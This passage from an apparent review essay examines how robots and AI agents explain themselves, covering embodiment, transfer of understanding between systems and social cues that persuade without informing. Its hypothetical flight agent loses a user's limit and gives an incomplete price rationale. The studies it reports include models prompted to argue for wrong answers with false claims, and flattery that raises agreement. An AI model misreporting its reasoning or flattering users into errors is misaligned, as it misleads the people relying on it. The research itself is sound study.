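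These studies measured liking, trust, disclosure and influence. None tested whether people could predict the language model's answers better when it had a body. Researchers could easily add such a test by asking participants, after a conversation with the robot or the laptop, to predict the model's answers to a few changed questions, as in Hong and Roth's experiment.

### Pointing at the same object

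A body can help with an explanation, for example by showing the nurse which of three carts is in the way. Software can also do this by highlighting the cart in a camera image, and the flight agent can highlight its chosen fare in a list. Gloria had no physical body, but some of the people who saw her as a character said that her gestures towards the picture helped direct their attention. A highlight is probably more precise than a pointing arm for small objects, but the nurse has to match the picture to the real corridor.

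A designer can also put the highlight into the scene. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) tested this in virtual reality by projecting explanations of a robot's navigation into its surroundings. Participants rated their understanding at 5.5 on average with the explanations and 4.6 with no display, while their trust did not change significantly. The average was also 5.5 when they saw only the robot's laser readings. For navigation, it may be enough to show people what the robot detects, but testing whether they could predict its route would be more convincing than self-ratings.

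For text, the nearest equivalent is a comment attached to the user's own work. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) studied 148 students who could use a chatbot and a tool that reviewed their mathematical proofs. Students who used the chatbot more tended to get lower exam scores afterwards, while use of the review tool had no detectable link to scores. These are only associations, and students with less confidence in their abilities used both tools more. The study gives a reason to be careful with chat, but it doesn't show that comments attached to students' work improve learning.

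### Showing what comes next

Legible motion lets an observer infer a robot's goal while the robot is still moving. The closest equivalent in software is a visible plan. Before acting, the flight agent could list its steps: search, read the fare rules, cancel the old booking and buy a new ticket. The traveller could then object to the cancellation before it happens.

A plan on a screen is less dependable than a robot's movement because a software agent can display one plan and carry out another. A travel-booking agent comes closer if the traveller can watch it fill in the form and see 4 p.m. in the arrival field before it pays. The designer would have to add a pause before payment, because the agent can complete a form far faster than anyone can read it, whereas a robot's slowness already gives people time to react.

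### Attention to the task and the explanation

An explanation also takes attention away from whatever the person is doing. Han, Allspaw and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, argue that some research on software agents doesn't apply to robots, partly because about half of the explanation systems in an earlier review used text and many robots have no screen. A phone can display the text instead, but a nurse can't safely read it while pushing a bed.

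*A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for the robot iCub to explain how it worked out whom a speaker was addressing. It could say which part of the speaker's turn had mattered most, show heatmaps and other graphics on a large screen behind it, or use its face, with its eyebrows indicating a direction and its mouth showing whether it was more than 80 percent confident. Sixty people watched a video and rated each kind of explanation on seven-point scales.

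| Channel | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 5.26 | 5.04 | 2.80 |
| Screen | 5.03 | 4.74 | 3.28 |
| Face | 4.30 | 4.38 | 2.63 |

People were significantly less satisfied with the face than with speech or the screen, but they found the screen significantly more intrusive than the face. Bečková and colleagues point out that facial cues don't interrupt a conversation or draw people's eyes to a screen, but that people may not understand them. Viewers have to learn that a raised eyebrow stands for "left," much as they learn what an icon means. The three channels gave different information, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the channel.

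The viewers had nothing else to do while they watched, so the ratings don't measure how much attention each channel would take from a real task. A better test would give nurses a task, deliver the same sentence through the robot's speaker, an earpiece and a phone, and record the nurses' mistakes on the task and their predictions of the robot's route. The earpiece matters most because, like the robot's voice, it leaves the nurse's eyes and hands free, but it doesn't need a body.

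## Whether people carry their understanding from one system to another

A nurse who has worked with a delivery robot for months has habits for interpreting a machine's explanations and will use them on the next system. Those habits may save the nurse a lot of learning, or they may mislead. Researchers have studied which of these happens mostly with programs that predict prices or risks, because they can express what a person has learned about such a program in numbers and check whether the person applies it to another system.

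### What explanations leave behind

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on how explanations change people's own judgement. In the first, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest 10 units of money with a borrower they didn't know, who would either pay them back double or keep everything. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, which one group saw along with LIME scores for each trait. Everyone then judged the first ten borrowers again without help. Participants did not learn the outcome of any decision.

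People who had seen only the predictions went back to weighing the traits much as before. Those who had seen the scores still put 149 percent more weight on competitiveness and 59 percent more on patience than at the start, even after the scores were removed. They made the more profitable choice 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for those who had seen only the predictions.

The group that had seen the scores did worst with the most competitive borrowers. The scores counted competitiveness heavily against these borrowers, and the group invested with only 45 percent of them, compared with 55 percent in the other group. But the most competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as everyone else (77 percent against 80). Someone who invested with every borrower would have been right nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with the AI's 69 percent.

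The second experiment tested whether such beliefs spread to a different market. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 property professionals to estimate prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. One group had no help, another saw an AI system's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP scores. Beliefs about what each feature was worth changed by an average of 299 euros in the group that saw the scores, and by about 165 euros in each of the other groups. When the professionals held a belief confidently, the scores had about three times as much influence if they supported the belief as if they did not.

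Everyone then priced one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany, without help. The AI system had no data from Chemnitz, and the researchers found that prices there depend on considerably different factors.

| Help with the Frankfurt and Cologne flats | Average estimate, few Green voters | Average estimate, many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
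| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions and SHAP scores | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

In the scores for Frankfurt and Cologne, the difference between a district with few Green voters and one with many was about 1,265 euros. The professionals who saw those scores applied more than twice that difference in Chemnitz. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each person priced only one Chemnitz flat and the results for districts with many Green voters were only weakly significant (p < 0.1). Their estimates were also not significantly less accurate than those of the other groups. The result is still fairly good evidence that an explanation can change decisions about a place it doesn't cover.

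The belief that spread here was about housing, since there was no second AI system to understand. The nurse's case involves a further step, from beliefs about one machine to beliefs about another.

### When one system's failure counts against the rest

Distrust can spread easily from one AI system to others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In a study of 684 people, the assistant had a name and was either an AI or a human. Those who read about the AI thought worse of AIs in general, but the human's behaviour did not significantly affect readers' view of humans in general. In an earlier study of 720 people, the groups were narrower (chatbot assistants and human personal assistants), and the bad impression spread to both about equally.

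Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a similar result. After one of several algorithms they had used performed badly, people were less willing to use the others, even for unrelated tasks.

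These studies measured blame and willingness to use a system, and most used written scenarios. They suggest that a nurse whose robot has lost a delivery might also avoid the flight agent, without learning anything about how either works.

### Adding to what people already know

One way to prevent false generalisation is to explain how the new system differs from the old one. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tried this in *Incremental XAI*, within a single system that predicts house prices. For ordinary houses, the explanation valued each additional 1,000 square feet of living area at $95,000. For houses over 2,500 square feet, it raised that figure by $120,000 to $215,000. The training favoured explanations that left most figures unchanged between the two groups, so that people had less to remember.

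The researchers compared four kinds of explanation with 160 participants, who had to predict the AI's price without seeing the explanation. People who had learned one set of weights for all houses were off by $270,100 on average. The average error was $172,600 for the other three kinds, which were the incremental version, a separate set of weights for large houses, and weights fitted to each house with LIME.

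The incremental version did not lead to significantly better predictions or recall than two separate sets of weights, but people made predictions faster with it. Those who had learned the incremental version or the single set took 46.8 seconds per prediction, compared with 55.7 for the other two groups. On large houses, people who had learned from the individual LIME explanations did worse than those who had learned the incremental or separate weights. The LIME group had trouble carrying their understanding even from one house to another. The participants were also unusually good with numbers or unusually patient, since 336 others had failed the screening questions.

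### From diabetes to heart disease

In February 2026, Wang, Zhang and Lim extended the idea to pairs of systems in *Transferable XAI*. They start from a linear explanation, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

ỹ = average prediction + w₁(x₁ − average x₁) + w₂(x₂ − average x₂) + …

Here ỹ is the explanation's estimate of what the AI will predict, each x is an input and each w is its weight. The weights for the system that people already know form a list, w_O (O for "original"). The weights for the new system form another, w_T (T for "target"). The explanation teaches people how to turn one into the other:

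w_T = A w_O + b

A is a table of multipliers and b is a list of amounts to add. The method uses them in three ways.

| What is different | What happens to the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The subgroup of cases | Add b and leave A neutral | Living area in large houses: 95 + 120 = 215 |
| The task | Multiply each weight by its own number in A | Age counts 1.6 times as much |
| The inputs | Combine old weights into new ones through A | Body mass index becomes weight and height |

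The main example of a new task moves from a program that predicts diabetes to one that predicts heart disease. The weight on body mass index (BMI) stays the same, and the weight on age is multiplied by 1.6. The weight on average blood sugar changes sign and is divided by 5.1, so its multiplier is −1/5.1, or about −0.2. The table applies these changes to invented diabetes weights and an invented patient, with an average risk of 20 percent for both diseases.

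| Input | Patient compared with average | Diabetes weight | Multiplier | Heart disease weight | Adds to diabetes risk | Adds to heart disease risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | +4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Age | +10 years | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5 | 8 |
| Blood sugar | +1 | 10 | −0.2 | −2 | 10 | −2 |
| Total, with the average of 20 | | | | | 39 | 30 |

A doctor who kept the diabetes weights would expect a heart disease risk of 39 percent instead of 30, mostly because of blood sugar.

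The reversed sign is a good reason for caution. High blood sugar is a known risk factor for heart disease, so the negative weight probably reflects how this model combines its inputs and is weak evidence about the disease itself. Wang, Zhang and Lim acknowledge that a model can learn false relationships and that their method will then pass them on. The experiments by Bauer and colleagues raise the question of whether a doctor would still believe that high blood sugar lowers the risk after they stopped using the program.

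When the new model uses different inputs, the two explanations should still give the same prediction for the same patient. Suppose the old model uses BMI and the new one uses weight and height. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.70 metres tall, an extra kilogram raises BMI by about 0.35 and an extra centimetre lowers it by about 0.28. If each unit of BMI adds 2 points of risk, each kilogram must add 0.7 points and each centimetre must subtract 0.56. In general, if a table M converts the new inputs to the old ones, the weights in the new explanation are w_T = Mᵀw_O, where w_O contains the weights in the old explanation and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This is only an approximation for BMI, because the effect of an extra kilogram depends on height and rises to 0.44 for someone who is 1.50 metres tall.

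The training keeps each explanation close to its AI model and penalises differences between the two explanations, so most weights should stay the same. The linked explanations captured 72 percent of the variation in the diabetes model's predictions and 74 percent for heart disease, the same as separate explanations did.

### Testing the explanations on a new task

The task experiment had 400 participants. Each worked on either health or air pollution, with the work split about evenly between the two topics. The air pollution tasks were to predict the concentrations of fine particles (PM2.5) and of a class that also includes coarser ones (PM10). Everyone saw explanations for the original task. For the new task, they saw no explanation, the original weights, a separate set of new weights, or the original weights with their multipliers.

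Each participant had 20 cases from a mixture of both tasks. They predicted the output (forward simulation) before and after seeing any explanation their group received, and then saw the correct answer. Afterwards, they tried to recall the weights and say which ones had grown, shrunk or reversed.

The researchers also used a version of a measure called weight of advice. It usually describes how far people move from their first estimate towards someone's advice. Here it describes which of two explanations a person's answer is closer to:

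log(distance from the wrong task's explanation) − log(distance from the right task's explanation)

For the patient above, a guess of 32 percent for heart disease is 7 points from the diabetes figure and 2 points from the correct one. With natural logarithms, the score is log 7 − log 2, or about 1.25. A guess of 37 would score −1.25, which suggests the person was using the diabetes weights. The score does not measure accuracy alone, because a guess of 28 is also 2 points from the correct figure but scores 1.70.

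A second experiment, with 222 participants, tested a change in the model's inputs. The health models shared some inputs but used either BMI and high blood pressure or weight and height for the rest. The pollution models used either air pressure or temperature. There were three groups this time, because showing the original explanation would have revealed inputs that the new model did not have.

The researchers made 70 comparisons in each experiment, so they lowered the threshold for significance to p ≤ 0.0205 for new tasks and p ≤ 0.0114 for new inputs. The table shows whether the kind of explanation made a significant difference overall by those thresholds.

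| Measure | New task, pollution | New task, health | New inputs, pollution | New inputs, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weight of advice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recalling the new weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describing how old and new are related | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| General ease of use | No | No | No | No |

The first row slightly understates how well the method worked, because it averages over old and new cases. In the last three columns, the explanation's effect on people's predictions differed significantly between old and new cases, as one would expect if the explanation mainly helped with the new ones.

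The clearest success was on the new pollution task, where people who saw the multipliers predicted the output better than all three other groups. They were also better at judging how much each weight had changed. It is less clear whether they recalled the new weights better. The paper's text reports that they did better than the other groups, but its summary table for pollution shows a difference only from people who had no explanation. On the health task with new inputs, the linked explanation was no better than a separate one at helping people predict new cases or recall the weights.

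The participants did not find the linked explanations easier to use. One of the 16 students interviewed for the task study called them "a bit complex for me", and several preferred a separate explanation because it was simpler. The display for new inputs was even harder to use because it added a diamond-shaped grid of conversions. Six of the 11 students who used it found the relationships clear, but two, including a nursing student, did not understand the grid.

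### Copying the old weights

The interviews show how people overgeneralise when nobody tells them what has changed. In the task study, one student calculated predictions for the new disease mentally, using the old disease's weights. In the study of new inputs, another student copied the old weights into the new model. For inputs the old model did not have, this student used the number that had been in the same position on the screen. A third did much the same but adjusted the numbers by around 10 percent.

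The students' reasoning was understandable, since the two models looked alike, many of their weights were similar, and the students had no better evidence. The nurse would be reasoning in a similar way if they read the flight agent's "because" as if it came from a map of the corridor.

A separate, accurate explanation of the new model did not entirely prevent the problem. Some students who had this explanation assumed that two inputs with similar weights must be closely related. Others memorised each set of weights separately, which avoids copying but takes a lot of work, and one student expected to forget them after a while.

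### How far the results reach

Both models in each pair were predictors trained on the same dataset, with linear explanations and closely related inputs. Wang, Zhang and Lim say the method would not suit systems as different as one that prices houses and one that diagnoses disease. They also exclude generative AI, because its outputs are partly random and have too many dimensions, and reinforcement learning, because its decisions are not independent, so the method does not cover the flight agent or many robot controllers.

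The participants' task was also easier than the nurse's in one respect, because they saw cases from both systems in a single session of about 70 minutes and never got used to one before seeing the other. Someone with months of experience with one system might find its weights harder to give up. The prediction score measured how well people predicted the output of the linear explanation, not that of the AI model. For health, the explanation misses more than a quarter of the variation in the model's predictions, so a person could score very well and still be wrong about the model.

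### Looking for a mapping from the robot to the flight agent

Applying the formula to the nurse's two systems requires finding their weights first. The robot may well have some. Suppose its planner adds 1 for each minute, 2 for each person in the way and 4 for each door, and chooses the route with the lowest total. Then w_O is (1, 2, 4), the weights the planner really uses. Suppose also that the flight agent's choices at step 2, when it still has the noon limit in its notes, fit weights of 3 for price, 5 for lateness and 1 for the number of stops. Then w_T is (3, 5, 1).

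A matrix A that converts the robot's weights into the flight agent's can help the nurse only if the inputs it connects are related and the same A works for the next case. The existence of A shows neither, because some matrix will turn any list of weights into any other, as long as the first is not all zeros. For example, multiplying the robot's weights by 3, 2.5 and 0.25 gives exactly the flight agent's, but this pairs people in a corridor with late arrivals, and doors with stopovers, only because of their order in the lists.

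The second condition fails within a single run. When the noon limit drops out of the agent's notes at step 3, the agent's weight for lateness falls from 5 to 0, so the multiplier of 2.5 is wrong from then on. The robot's weight for doors stays at 4 until an engineer changes it. A language model may also weigh price differently when the traveller rewords the request, and then there is no fixed w_T to map to.

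A useful mapping is more likely between two delivery robots from different makers if both planners weigh travel time against the number of doors on a route. The nurse could learn that the new robot's planner gives doors half as much weight. A useful mapping might also exist between the robot and a language-model agent that sends robots on their rounds, if the agent has to use the planner's weights.

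The comparison between the robot and the flight agent would probably have to be in words. Someone could tell the nurse that the flight agent's stated reasons are less dependable than the robot's. As with the multipliers, the nurse would start from what they already know and adjust it. None of these experiments tested comparisons in words.

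## When social responses make an explanation persuasive but not informative

The wording of the flight agent's "because" could be enough to earn the nurse's trust, regardless of the nurse's experience with the robot. Suppose the agent has lost the noon limit and bought the afternoon flight. It could say that it chose the flight for its price. Or it could say that it knows how tiring a cancellation is, compared the options carefully, and feels confident that this flight offers the best value. Both messages give price as the reason and leave out the lost limit. If the traveller accepts the longer one more readily, its friendly, confident tone has made it more persuasive without adding anything about how the agent works.

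### Treating machines as social partners

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed the idea that "computers are social actors", or CASA. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) summarises the finding that people respond socially to computers even when they know the machines are not human. In one of the best-known experiments, people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, much as they might avoid criticising a colleague to their face. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, describe this social response as an unconscious use of the rules people follow with each other.

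The original CASA effect may be fading. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, disputes that it still holds for the machines on which researchers first found it. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Machines can nonetheless persuade young adults, and did so very easily in several of the experiments below, which used students.

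In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) list four things that make people trust a chatbot: fluent language, an apparent social presence, quick and consistent answers, and ease of use. A developer can improve all four without making the answers more accurate. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose goals the company sets, and they base this on earlier research, not a new experiment. The comparison suits a shopping assistant better than a hospital's delivery robot, which has nothing to sell, but either can sound more certain than it should.

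### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported four experiments on whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother.

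Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible, using false claims if necessary.

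Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. The third assigned feedback at random and ended with the question the participant had been most confidently right about, so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer. It also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for about half the participants. The fourth gave everyone feedback and compared a language model with human advisers.

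| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

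With feedback, people in the third experiment learned to tell helpful models from unhelpful ones. Helpful models persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. That gap could easily be due to chance, so there was no detectable difference between the two kinds of model, and the result doesn't show that unhelpful models were more persuasive.

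The learning was also incomplete. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the adviser fail four times in a row still switched to its answer 61 percent of the time. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would have missed much of their reliance on it. The choice of question explains part of the 61 percent, since people with so little confidence would have switched about 40 percent of the time by chance.

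Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and found that whether true arguments were more persuasive than false ones depended on how confident people were in their first answer. For participants who were 50 percent confident, true and false arguments worked about equally well. At 90 percent confidence, true arguments had an advantage of around 17 percentage points. People who called themselves experts in the subject were no harder to persuade than others, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

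These experiments tested advice that came with reasons, not explanations of how the system itself worked. The model gave arguments about billiard balls, and nobody asked why it had recommended one answer over the other or tried to predict what it would do next. The results without feedback are probably more relevant to explanations, because users rarely find out whether a system's explanation of itself is true. For example, the traveller will learn that the flight lands at four, but not whether the agent chose it for its price.

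Other reasons for caution about the exact figures are that participants earned nothing extra for right answers and that all five conversations took place in one session. The models also misled people on purpose, whereas most chatbots that give bad advice do so by mistake.

### One-line hints, human advisers and flattery

The hint in the third experiment stated the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons. On the last question, people accepted that answer 17 percent of the time after the hint and 42 percent of the time after a conversation. The answer was always wrong, so the conversation misled people more often. But a conversation adds arguments, fluent language and a chance to ask questions all at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was social.

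With feedback, a good record also increased acceptance of the hints, and on the main measure this increase was not significantly smaller than the one for conversations. This suggests that a personal bond contributed little to the effect. People may have treated the model's record like that of any other signal, such as a weather forecast.

In the fourth experiment, people agreed with the models 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. On the last question, where every adviser disagreed with the participant, the published results imply rates of about 71 percent for the models and 48 percent for the humans. A perfect record greatly increased agreement with the models but made no significant difference for the humans.

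This doesn't show that people prefer machines, because the human advisers were other participants, who often knew no more about the question than the person they advised. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when they argued for the right answer, 35 percent of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5 percent for the model. For example, one told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Advisers who knew the subject, such as a physics teacher, might have done much better.

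Jones and colleagues had a language model label 14 features in 3,563 conversations to see which tactics were associated with successful persuasion. Flattery was the strongest predictor. When the adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 71 percent. The analysis controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation, including whether they had disagreed.

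Still, nobody assigned the flattery at random, and a model may flatter people who already seem willing to agree. Flattery is also not necessary for persuasion. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

### Advice from a friend or from the health department

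Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, varied who a chatbot appeared to be by showing 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same medical content. A plain version stated, for example, that babies should get the BCG vaccine at birth. A "friend" version attributed this to Radhika, a health worker in the same area. A third cited the share of local health workers who followed this practice, and the fourth cited health department guidelines.

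The workers compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one they preferred. They then read four answers, about half of them wrong, and decided whether to follow each one. Two answers were about routine questions and two about harder situations, such as a family that resists a hospital birth.

| Chatbot | Preferred | Followed right advice, routine | Followed wrong advice, routine | Followed right advice, hard | Followed wrong advice, hard |
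|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 87% | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Local statistics | 59% | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Plain | 36% | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Health department | 18% | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

The workers liked the friend version best and followed its wrong advice about 90 percent of the time on routine questions. They liked the health department's chatbot least, but they told its right advice from its wrong advice far better than they did with any other version. A designer who chose the version workers liked best would therefore have picked the most dangerous one.

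The groups were small. The 90 percent is consistent with 18 of 20 answers, and the 9 percent with 1 of 11. Across routine and hard questions, the workers followed 34 of the friend's 36 wrong answers and 2 of the department's 25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are much less certain. The workers also read single screens and could not ask a follow-up question.

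The interviews suggest how the effect came about. One worker described agreeing with the friendly version as "just a quick yes". Another slowed down when she read the official-style version, compared the answer with what she knew, and noticed the mistake.

Tone probably wasn't the only cause, though. The friend's messages also included a claim that a nearby colleague had done the same thing, which would be real evidence if true. The workers couldn't check this during the test, but they could compare a supposed guideline with their training. The official version might work less well for people who have never seen the guidelines, and could even do harm if they obey anything that sounds official.

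### Warmth and personal references

A warm tone alone may not persuade anyone. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, May 2026) describes an experiment with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the barrier's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts, and decided again.

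The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments. Its warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. Its personal version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, so a keen gardener might read about drainage in flower beds. Some participants got a version that was both warm and personal, and some got one that was neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while the version with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that praise and tailoring may reveal an intention to persuade and that analogies about someone's hobby may dilute the argument.

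People's decisions hardly varied with the style. Across the groups, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither addition significantly changed trust. The scenario had no correct answer, so the switches weren't necessarily mistakes. Everyone talked to an assistant, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds after reading the same counterarguments in a leaflet.

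This need not contradict the health-worker study, because the two manipulations were quite different. A story about what Radhika did seems to give a reason to believe a claim, and it comes from someone in the same job, whereas an emoji gives no reason to believe that a budget is too large. Friendliness may matter mostly when it makes a claim look like the experience of someone the user would trust.

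### Misleading explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (February 2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations deliberately written to make wrong answers convincing. More than 200 people rated their trust in right and wrong AI answers and reported the basis for each rating. They cited the explanation itself about 65 percent of the time. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

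Prior knowledge helped people judge which answers to trust. When they said they had relied on it, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy tasks, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones, but on hard tasks they trusted wrong answers slightly more.

Despite the near-equal scores, people seem to have noticed some mistakes. Across all the ratings, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers. People who spot a mistake are likely to say that they used their own knowledge, so the group that relied on the explanation would contain mostly people who had noticed no problem. The near-equal scores are still a practical worry, because people tend to ask for an explanation when they don't know enough to check the answer themselves. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the AI's other answers.

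### What makes a social robot convincing

A robot can use physical cues that a text message can't. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) reviews research on robots that encourage healthy behavior, such as drinking more water or taking medicine. In 13 studies (34 percent), the robots used physical cues to seem more present, for example by moving closer. Five studies mentioned eye contact, and in nine the robot adapted its message to the person. These figures don't measure whether the techniques work.

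Some evidence suggests that such cues do work. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) cites 2012 research by Chidambaram and colleagues in which a robot's vocal and nonverbal cues both influenced persuasion. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), participants thought the gestures and voice of a robot running on a language model had a particularly strong effect. But the robot mostly persuaded people with short reasoned arguments and modest suggestions, as a chatbot might, so people may misjudge what persuaded them.

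González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, tested a robot's apparent confidence. Forty Swedish high-school students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot that had an animated face. The robot argued for the right answer on six and the wrong answer on two. The students chose an answer, heard the robot's view and arguments, and chose again. They did not find out who was right.

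On four of the statements, the robot seemed certain, neutral or uncertain, depending on the group. When certain, it spoke faster, nodded and used phrases such as "I'm convinced". When uncertain, it paused, tilted its head and hedged. Students whose first answer differed from the robot's switched 94.4 percent of the time when the robot seemed certain, 82.6 percent when it was neutral and 71.4 percent when it seemed uncertain.

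Those percentages fit 17 of 18 cases, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14. With counts this small, a difference as large as the one between the first and last would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time. The researchers' own analysis, which adjusts for the students' ability and question difficulty, found a clearly significant difference between the certain and uncertain robots. On the two statements where the robot was wrong, it always acted neutral, and the students gave in 34 times out of 45.

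Students who used language models more were also more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers. They may have carried their trust in chatbots over to the robot, just as the nurse might carry trust in a robot over to a chatbot. But frequent users could also differ from the other students in ways that explain the result.

Some cues seem to work for both robots and chatbots. Signs of doubt reduce acceptance in both. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of a search engine based on a language model, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people trust its answers less and agree with them less. Reasoned arguments also appear to work whether or not the system has a body. Gaze and physical closeness need a robot, or at least a face on a screen. The evidence on warmth and personalisation is too mixed to say whether they transfer.

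None of these studies gave a robot and a chatbot the same cues and compared the results. The power-plant study by Matarese and colleagues came closest, and there the robot had more influence than the computer in only one condition.

### Cues that convey doubt or failure

Social cues can also make people more careful. If a delivery robot sounds unsure about what is blocking the corridor, a nurse may look for herself before moving the linen cart. A hesitant voice is quick to understand, works without a screen and doesn't require her to interpret a percentage.

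A program's expressions of doubt are informative only if they appear more often when it is wrong. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases and expresses doubt in 25.

| | Wrong answers with doubt | Right answers with doubt | Share wrong when it expresses doubt | Share wrong when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt follows its errors | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 60% | 7% |
| Doubt appears at random | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 20% | 20% |

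Someone who checks only the 25 doubtful answers will find 15 errors in the first case and 5 in the second, even though the wording and tone could be identical in both. So a developer who gives a robot a hesitant voice has to base the hesitation on a good estimate of how likely the robot is to be wrong.

The high-school robot's doubt was not informative in this sense. The robot was right on all four statements where its certainty varied, so a student who disagreed with it was wrong. The students who resisted the uncertain robot were more independent, but they kept a wrong answer. The experiment shows that people respond to displays of doubt. It does not show whether such displays would have protected the students when the robot was wrong.

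An explanation can also reveal a fault through its content. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot scouted buildings and told people whether they needed protective gear. One version of the robot was always right, while another was right 80 percent of the time because its faulty camera missed armed people. Some participants got only the robot's recommendation. Others also got its confidence, such as "78% confident", or a report of what two or three of its sensors had detected.

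When the robot was faulty, better explanations were associated with better decisions, though Gurney and colleagues don't give the size of the effect in their summary. The sensor reports may have helped by revealing contradictions. If the camera detects no gunman but the microphone picks up threats, a person can tell that something is wrong and put on the gear. This depends on the facts in the message and would work just as well in plain text.

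In a second experiment, a robot learned from its mistakes as it went through 45 locations. People followed its decisions more often if it explained both the decisions and what it had learned than if it explained only the decisions or nothing. They also made more correct choices, so higher acceptance was a good sign here.

Ratings of the robot would have been a poor substitute for counting correct choices. In both experiments, the robot's sensor readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so people who used the same version got different results only because of their own choices. Those who had chosen better tended to rate the robot as having more benevolence and integrity. Ratings collected after a task that went well may therefore reflect the user's own good decisions rather than the quality of the robot's explanations.

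### Chatbots that correct themselves

In June 2026, Sen and Lee tested what happens when a friendly chatbot admits a mistake. They had 120 people chat with a chatbot called Drew, which asked about their day and their favourite food and shared some of its own preferences. Drew then made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

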